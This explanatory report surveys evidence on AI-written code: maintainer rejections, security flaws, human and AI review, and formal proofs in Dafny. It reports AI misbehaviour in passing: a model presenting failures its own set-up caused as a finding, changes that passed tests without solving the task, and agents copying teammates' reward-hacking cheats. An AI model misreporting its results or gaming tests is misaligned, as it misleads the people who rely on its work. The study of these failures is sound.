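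The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. They accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks Opus 4's code passed the tests where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed, and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

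How much these rejections matter depends on who will use the code. A maintainer has to work with a change for years, so duplicated code is a good reason to reject it. A researcher who needs one script for one dataset can tolerate clumsy code if the numbers are right. For her, the gap METR found overstates the problem, and the rejections that matter are those of code that passed the tests but did the wrong thing.

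### One attempt, no feedback

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their code in response to comments, and the comparison used their finished changes. METR thinks better prompting would resolve many of the complaints about quality. This seems likely, since an agent can often follow a project's conventions once told what they are.

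The review was artificial in other ways. Projects normally run their tests and style tools automatically on each pull request, a practice called continuous integration. These tools could not run on the old copies of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's assurance that the changes had passed a set of tests. In ordinary work, an agent could also read the tools' output and fix the problems before a person reviewed the code. The tasks were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average, and a much larger change gives a reviewer more to object to.

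The study's evidence is too weak to show that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers is growing. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose more slowly than the test scores by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a growing gap. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

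All five models are also old. Cohen's "very competent coder" appeared about half a year after the newest of them, and the top score on SWE-bench Verified has since reached 97%. A model with that score fails the tests on only 3% of tasks, so the useful number for a current model is the share of its passing changes that a maintainer would merge.

The closest thing to a repeat with a newer model is FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), more than twenty maintainers from 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change, and spent over 40 hours on each task. On the hardest part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 13.4%.

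Hyrax concludes that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests. That figure covers only tasks that Cognition had picked out as the hardest, so it is weak evidence about everyday changes, and the gap between the implied acceptance rate of 13.4% and METR's 40% doesn't show that models have become worse. Checking a change against requirements written in advance is also more consistent than having a maintainer read it, but it misses problems that nobody anticipated. The score still suggests that a leading model in mid-2026 had difficulty satisfying maintainers.

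### Work held to an employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI, whose agent runs METR had used, applied a similar test to its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models eleven tasks of the kind its staff do. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the background a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help.

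Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

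Coding and data analysis were among the models' strengths, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Its program may have counted the failures perfectly, but it took somebody who knew what the experiment was for to notice that the set-up had caused them.

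A score of 65% can leave a person with more than 35% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that someone still has to evaluate the output, including the parts that are right, to find the mistakes and fix each one.

Epoch removes tasks from the list once a model can do them, so the finding that no model met the standard is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining eleven tasks are ones that models still get wrong. They also reflect one employer's standards, and only some involve writing a program.

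### Working code that an attacker can exploit

A maintainer or an employer may also ask what happens if somebody misuses the program. Ordinary tests don't cover this, because they send the program the kind of input that an honest user would send. The following function for an online calculator would pass almost any test of its arithmetic:

```python
def calculate(expression):
    return eval(expression)
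```

Python's `eval` runs whatever text it receives as Python code. Given "2*(3+4)", it returns 14, and it handles brackets, decimals and negative numbers correctly. But if a visitor to the website types `__import__("os").listdir()`, it returns a list of files on the server, and other commands could delete them.

The programmer could repair this by accepting only digits, brackets, decimal points and arithmetic signs. But a visitor could still type 9\*\*9\*\*9, which in Python means 9 raised to the power of 9⁹. The result has about 370 million digits, and other visitors would have to wait while the server calculated it. Both the original function and the half-repaired one would pass a test suite written by someone thinking only of sums.

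Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used this calculator in *BaxBench* as one of 28 small web applications, among them a message board and a service that stores credit card numbers. They asked models to write the server side of each application in 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web applications), four of them for Python, for a total of 392 tasks. They ran ordinary tests of whether each program did its job, then ran real attacks on the same programs. Security experts wrote the attacks, which tried to read forbidden files, run commands on the server or recover stored passwords.

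Vero and colleagues tested eleven models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 wrote the highest share of working programs, at 60%, but ranked fourth for programs that both worked and survived the researchers' attacks, at about 29%. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini ranked first on that measure, at 35%. The researchers could exploit roughly half of o1's working programs, and the proportion was similar for the other models.

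The 35% is an upper limit, because a successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives may still be vulnerable to an attack nobody tried. On the other hand, the average includes less common languages and frameworks, where the models did worse on both counts. They generally did better in Python and JavaScript, so the overall figures probably somewhat understate their performance in Python.

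When given a general reminder to follow good security practice, the three models trained to reason at length wrote noticeably more secure programs, while the others barely improved. Vero and colleagues also tried naming every weakness the application might have. All the models they tested this way achieved their best security scores, but they generally wrote fewer working programs. Users could rarely give such instructions, because they would have to know every possible weakness in advance.

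Secure programs were usually only slightly longer than insecure ones that did the same job. The difference averaged 5.9%, but was 15.1% for the calculator, where the "eval" shortcut saves a lot of work. For some applications, adding a reminder was enough to change the programs from mostly insecure to mostly secure. In those cases the model evidently could write secure code but had not done so because the prompt didn't ask for it.

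BaxBench compares models with each other, not with human programmers, who also leave security flaws in web applications. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites several studies in which AI-generated code often contained security flaws, but also one by Asare and colleagues in which it was not demonstrably worse than human code. The models tested in BaxBench are almost two years old, so the exact percentages no longer describe the best systems.

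For much scientific code, this doesn't matter at first. When a researcher runs the calculator on her own laptop, nobody else can attack it. The risk begins when she puts the same script on the laboratory's website for colleagues to use, and rerunning the tests it passed on her laptop would not reveal that risk.

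## How people review AI-written code at work

METR paid its maintainers by the hour to read AI-written changes closely. In everyday projects, such changes often get much less recorded review.

### Reviews recorded on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub, all in projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61.4%. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but its table gives 31.09%, which fits the count of 4,034 pull requests.

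Some of the projects also had pull requests from people in the sample, so the two kinds can be compared.

| | All agent pull requests | Agent pull requests in shared projects | Human pull requests in shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

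In the shared projects, people took part about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the code. In the remaining projects, judging from the counts, people took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. The low overall figure therefore seems to be due more to the projects than to people neglecting AI-written code in particular.

Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without writing anything, and their method counts this as no review.

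People wrote 11,118 of the comments on the agents' pull requests. About 28% of these gave an agent instructions, such as telling it to fix a style error, and 7% dealt with other automatic tools. The remaining 65% combine detailed criticism of the code with brief replies like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because the researchers could not reliably separate the two. In the shared projects, instructions to agents made up 26% of people's comments on agents' code and 2% of their comments on code written by people.

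Haider and Zimmermann studied the content of 19,450 comments on agents' code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers often raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security as well as correctness.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that projects had merged 24,014 (71.5%) of the same 33,596 pull requests. Only 5,350 reviews had any recorded human participation, so projects must have merged at least 18,664 of the agents' changes (78% of those merged) without a recorded human review.

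Merge rates varied by type of task. Projects merged 84% of changes to documentation, 79% of those to the set-up of automatic checks, and 74% of those to the scripts that build the program. They merged 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make code faster. OpenAI's Codex opened about two-thirds of the pull requests and had higher merge rates than the other agents, but its rates followed the same pattern, with 92% for documentation, 82% for bug fixes and 68% for attempts to make code faster.

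An unmerged pull request is weak evidence of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 of them, 38 of which had since disappeared. Nobody had seriously engaged with 228 of the requests, 142 duplicated other work, and another 99 failed automatic checks. Reviewers found the code wrong or incomplete in only 34.

Review is more common in some other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source projects related to AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it.

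### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company writes its software in Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The researchers could attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI tools. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so its cause is less certain.

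Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automatic review | about 19% | about 84% |

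Reviewers commented on more pull requests by the end, even though the percentage that received comments fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that received a reviewer's written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

At the company, humans approved half of the pull requests without commenting, a kind of review that Duma and colleagues could not see. If open-source maintainers behave similarly, humans also approved many of the changes that have no recorded review, though an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the change.

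### What reverts can reveal

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly during the study. The researchers estimated that reverts per developer increased 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold increase in pull requests overall.

Developers usually revert a change when it causes a visible problem, somebody traces the problem to it, and undoing it is easier than repairing it. A stable revert rate is therefore good evidence that AI-written changes did not suddenly start breaking the product, but poor evidence about errors that nobody notices. The function that overstated a researcher's uncertainty tenfold would run for years without an error message, and nobody would revert it. Revert rates also don't reflect security flaws that nobody has exploited or code that will be hard to maintain.

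A developer with an AI tool may also find it easier to repair a faulty change than to undo it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to count. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but do not rule out slower damage.

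### What reviewers say about the workload

Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...* that 45% of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. A shortage of human reviewers is good for its business, so the figure needs support from other sources.

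He and colleagues report that the load on each reviewer at their company doubled. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026.

In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. However, 58% said reviewers understood the code's purpose but not every detail, and 11% said they mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 22% said their organisation counted the defects that reached users, so most of these companies may have no good measure of what their reviews miss. Reviewers also use AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review.

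Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than before approving a human-written one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

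At He and colleagues' company, people's reviews of AI-written and other changes differed less than these answers suggest. AI-written changes attracted about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. They went through no more rounds of revision, and people were no more likely to review them.

### Whether reviewers notice the errors

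More reviewing would help only if reviewers noticed the errors. Brodeur and colleagues asked research teams to find errors in published studies, and the teams missed most of the known ones, whether or not they used AI.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a suggested revision to a piece of code, as GitHub users can do with one click. Some of the revisions were wrong, and according to Rahman and colleagues, developers accepted more of the wrong ones when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written made no statistically clear difference.

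People seem to look for longer at code that is labelled as AI-written. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at those parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. However, their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

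An experiment gives some reason to think that labelling AI-written code might help people check it. In 2024, Tang and colleagues observed 28 people, mostly or entirely students, as they checked and repaired code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those who knew that a model had written the code searched and verified more, and repaired it better, but found the work more mentally demanding. The paper also points out that a label may lose its effect once nearly every change carries one, as 90% did at one company.

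People can also be too confident in code they produced with AI. In 2023, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The experiment was about writing code, but people who write with an assistant are also the first to review its output.

None of these experiments shows what share of errors a reviewer would find in an ordinary AI-written change. Khojah and colleagues could have measured something close to this share, because they knew where the faults were.

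### Why plausible code is hard to check

An invented example shows one reason why reviewers miss errors. A hospital wants the average age of its patients, and a model writes this function:

```python
def average_age(patients):
    ages = [p["age"] for p in patients if p["age"]]
    return sum(ages) / len(ages) if ages else 0
```

The condition at the end of the second line looks like a sensible way to leave out patients with no recorded age, but it also leaves out newborn babies because Python treats the number 0 as false. For patients aged 0, 0, 30 and 50, the function returns 40 instead of the correct average, 20. A test with four adults would pass. To find the error, the reviewer has to think of newborns, even though nothing in the code refers to them.

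Many errors in current models' code are similarly hard to see. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200 errors from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on difficult Python tasks that use many libraries. The code mostly followed the request but differed in a detail, for example by dropping records the user wanted to keep or returning a substitute value instead of reporting an error. Of the errors that a person could recognise from a plain description of the program, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something open and the model made a reasonable guess.

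Reviewers of AI-written code also lack some of the clues they use to judge a colleague's work. They may know that a colleague is careful, or has worked on that part of the program for years, and they can ask why she chose a particular method. Clumsy code can warn them that a colleague didn't fully understand the problem, but a model's code often looks tidy even when it is wrong.

### A plain-language account of the code

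Yuan and colleagues built a tool that describes a Python program in structured English for users who may not be able to read the code. Fixed rules translate most of the program, so the description can't skip a step as an ordinary summary might. A language model describes the harder parts, such as library calls. For the hospital function, the description would have to say that the code includes a patient only if her age is neither missing nor zero. A nurse could immediately correct the exclusion of patients aged zero, but a summary such as "skip patients without an age" would hide it.

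The tool then compares the description with the user's original request. Where the two may not match, it highlights the line and asks the user a question, such as whether an extra step is intended. The user confirms or corrects the line, and a model repairs the code. Finally, a separate program searches for inputs that would break the rules the user has approved.

This approach could help with many errors, because a person could recognise 82% of DeepSeek's errors and 83% of Claude's from the description, usually by reading one line and a few lines around it. Most of the remaining errors involved details of Python or its libraries.

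Across two models and two sets of tasks, single-attempt success rates rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. However, most of this evidence comes from simulated users. A language model that could see the correct program answered the questions. A real user may not know the answers, particularly in an unfamiliar field.

Eight real users also tried the tool, on eight tasks that the model's first program had failed. Each used the tool on two tasks and other methods on the rest. Their success rate with the tool fell between the rates that simulated users achieved with the two models. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because it rests on only 16 attempts.

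The tool also takes up the user's time. With GPT-5.4, it asked an average of about nine questions per task on general programming and 86 on programs based on finance papers. More than half of the questions led to a change in the code, but few people would want to answer 86 questions about one program. A simpler aid is to show reviewers the request given to the model. Fourteen of the 32 participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment used the request, either as a list of requirements or as background.

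### The case against relying on review

In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) argues that human review can't make AI coding tools worthwhile. He cites research showing that reviewers tire after about an hour and find few defects if they read more than about 400 lines in that time. He guesses that most people can manage about two such sessions a day, so a developer who properly reviews everything an AI tool writes could accept fewer than 1,000 lines a day, including tests and routine code. He adds that these limits come from reviews of human-written code, and that reviewers may do worse with a model's.

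At He and colleagues' company, the average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the request to double output and 12,500 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing those changes would take 13 hours a month before the request and 31 hours in April 2026. If developers shared the April work equally, each would spend about an hour and a half per working day on review. By Depierre's figures, reviewing every change would be barely possible even there, and would take up most of the time that people can concentrate on review. The company instead let the share of changes reviewed by humans fall.

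Depierre's argument also applies to code that people write. Reviewers of human code tire just as quickly, and human programmers make mistakes too, such as the faulty reference solutions in HumanEval. Depierre accepts that quick reviews are useful for spreading knowledge and enforcing simple rules, but thinks AI-written code needs more. The stable revert rate at the company is some evidence that quick reviews were enough to avoid obvious breakage, but it is unknown whether they were enough to avoid hidden errors.

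Reviewers may not need to read every line with equal care. If a person can recognise four out of five errors from a description, and usually from a few lines of it, a tool that picks out the right lines could save a lot of reading. Companies can also choose which changes an expert should review. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that he would send changes to payments, access rules and databases to an engineer responsible for that area. His company releases most low-risk changes without human review. Gill has a product to sell, but the same principle would let a researcher spend her time checking the statistical method rather than the colours of a graph.

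Some open-source projects make the contributor do more of the checking. According to Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found rules on AI in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Requiring human involvement saves maintainers time only if contributors follow the rule, and maintainers often can't tell from a tidy pull request whether anyone has read the code.

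## AI reviewers and machine proofs as substitutes for human checking

A team with too few reviewers can have another model read the code, or use software to prove mathematically that the code meets a written specification. AI review is already routine at some companies, including one that doubled its output. Proof is rarer, but it can cover every possible input, which no reviewer or set of tests can do.

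### A critic for ChatGPT's code

In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. People rated ChatGPT's answers as part of its training, and OpenAI worried that these raters would miss more mistakes as the mistakes became subtler.

To train CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew where the bug was. The team trained another model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

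In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass this check, as "/safedir_old" would. It also exaggerated lesser points, such as the function opening files only for reading.

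CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the libraries. Some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The team had trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

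CriticGPT had an advantage on the inserted bugs because they resembled the ones in its training. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But an earlier rater had noticed those mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether CriticGPT finds ChatGPT's mistakes when people miss them.

CriticGPT also reported non-existent bugs much more often than people did. Some contractors therefore started from its critique and deleted, edited or added comments. Other contractors preferred these joint reviews to reviews by unaided people about 60% of the time. The joint reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms, so people helped mainly by removing mistaken comments.

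An early critic's comments did not significantly help contractors on harder problems, where they had twenty minutes to decide which of two contest programs was correct without running either.

### AI review in everyday use

CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT's successor, which can read a whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms.

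The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It wants comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a person must still check every comment an AI reviewer makes, which takes five minutes per comment. If a correct comment saves an hour and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes, a reviewer that is right half the time saves an average of 20 minutes per comment, while one that is right a tenth of the time wastes 8.

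The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written without human help, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. On pull requests by people, 53% of comments led to a change. A change is only rough evidence that a comment was right, and these figures don't measure what the reviewer missed.

Reviewing code can take much less computing than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the coding model's computing. However, reducing the reviewer's computing worsened its results more on Codex's code than on human code. The coder and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may well share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

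*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared how often GitHub projects merged agents' pull requests after different kinds of review. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68% of those that only people had commented on. This doesn't show that AI reviews are worse, because a human comment is also a sign that somebody in the project was interested in the change. Many of the AI comments on abandoned pull requests were trivial, but the researchers did not examine the comments on merged ones, so they can't tell whether trivial comments led to the abandonment.

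### Correct code that AI reviewers reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on correct programs as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every bug. They used more than 700 short Python tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and asked the models whether each program met the task description. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

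The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

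The models did better on HumanEval, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still rejected 26% of the correct programs when they answered only yes or no.

The longest prompt made GPT-4o stricter but not more accurate. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and Mistral's model rejected fewer correct programs when asked for one.

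Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections described a supposed logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description. Some objections may have been reasonable, because a short description can have more than one sensible reading and Jin and Chen counted only the benchmark's reading as correct.

With error rates like these, a model's approval is much more reliable than its rejection. Suppose that 90 out of 100 programs are correct and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews them with its yes-or-no rates on MBPP, where it accepted 6.6% of the faulty programs. It would approve about 38 programs, of which about 98% would be correct. It would reject the other 62, of which only about 9 would be faulty, and a person would have to check all 62 to find them. The person would have over a third fewer programs to read, and the model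 would let through less than one faulty program on average.

Running the code reduces false rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on tests, and overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix did no better. Claude's false rejections on MBPP fell from 61% to 27%. But the method relied partly on the benchmark's tests, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. The models are also old, and a current reviewer that can run code would presumably do better.

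Rejecting bad code may not be enough when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated on a faulty test after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, although Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated.

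### What a proof establishes

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do, in a form that software can check. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification. This Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
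  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= m
  {
    if nums[k] > m { m := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification is the three lines that start with "requires" or "ensures". The list must not be empty, the result m must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger than m. Both "ensures" lines are necessary because, for the list 5, 3, 7, the first alone would allow the answer 3 and the second alone would allow 1,000.

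Dafny can't try every list, because there are infinitely many, so it uses the lines marked "invariant", which state what must be true before and after every round of the loop. The last one is that m is at least as large as each of the first k numbers. This is true at the start, when k is 1 and m is the first number. If it is true before a round, it is true afterwards, because the round compares m with the next number and keeps the larger. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so m is at least as large as every number in it, however long the list is. If the programmer had typed "<" instead of ">" in the comparison, a round could make this invariant false, and Dafny would report an error.

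Dafny uses an automatic prover called Z3, which sometimes needs hints to prove a true statement. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the code is wrong.

Models have become much better at writing specifications, invariants and hints. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed these annotations from 110 Dafny programs and asked models to write new ones from the remaining comments, code and tests. Within ten attempts, GPT-4 got 34.5% of the programs past the verifier and Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.4%.

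Existing proof tools offer little support for Python, so the program usually has to be written in another language too. Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten small Python programs into WhyML, a language with its own provers. The model failed on bubble sort, a standard textbook exercise, after ten attempts. When a specification was too complex to prove, the model tended to use the simplest one available instead.

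### Proofs of almost nothing

A proof shows only that code meets its specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much specifications required at three levels, on three sets of simple Python tasks.

| Level | Requirement | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dafny's verifier accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
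| 2 | The program has at least one "ensures" clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 | At least one "ensures" clause refers to a predicate or function defined in the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

A predicate is a named condition that is either true or false. The Level 1 figures are shares of all attempts, and the others are shares of the programs that the verifier accepted.

In 2025, Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published a method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reran it with Claude Opus 4.7. The example in the method's prompt has no "ensures" clause, which specifies what must be true of a program's result, and the model usually left the clause out too. In those cases, Dafny proved properties such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640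 programs, but only 1,270 passed the extended tests of HumanEval+.

The low percentages therefore describe one method and its prompt, and Claude could probably write far more specifications if asked. Level 3 is also a rough measure. The specification of "Largest" above is complete, but it would fail Level 3 because it states its conditions directly instead of naming a predicate. The following program, adapted from an example by Vempaty and colleagues, would pass all three levels if the predicate were in the specification file:

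```dafny
predicate IsLargest(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures IsLargest(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The code returns 0 for every list, including [5, 3, 7]. Dafny accepts it because the predicate, despite its name, requires only that the answer is not negative.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that accepts only programs that reach Level 3. They tested it on two sets of tasks in the programming language Rust, and 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible. On the second set, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed a check of the specification itself, which included trying it on right and wrong answers.

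### Reading the specification instead of the code

If code is proved to meet a specification, a person no longer has to check how the code works, but still has to decide whether the specification describes what she wanted. This is probably much less work. For example, "The result is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input" describes both the simplest sorting program and the most elaborate one. If an agent replaces ten lines of sorting code with five hundred that run faster, and the new code is proved to meet the same specification, the person has nothing new to read. That would avoid Depierre's objection that people can't properly read code as fast as models write it.

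Faria and colleagues' example of a binary search program supports this. The program has 23 lines of ordinary code, including its tests, and nine lines for the verifier. A person would have to read only five of those nine, because the other four just help the prover.

A model can also draft the specification. Faria and colleagues found that 106 of 110 generated specifications were logically equivalent to experts' versions. In one task, the program had to return a position where a value occurs in a list, or −1 if it is absent. One draft also allowed results below −1, and another required the first position although the description allowed any. Dafny accepted the code under both drafts, but tests exposed the faults. People had written those tests, so the process still relied on human checking, but at an earlier stage.

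The models also had correct programs to work from. In the four cases where a specification differed from the expert's, it matched what the code did. If the program were faulty, a model might write the fault into the specification, as models do when they write tests from faulty code.

There is little evidence on how much human effort specifications save. Seven master's students completed 86% of their tasks with Faria and colleagues' tool, in 6.2 minutes on average, compared with 42% in 11.1 minutes by hand. But the students were writing specifications and hints, not judging whether a finished specification was right. The closest evidence on that comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that people could recognise more than 80% of errors from a plain-language description of the code, but a specification in Dafny's notation is harder to read.

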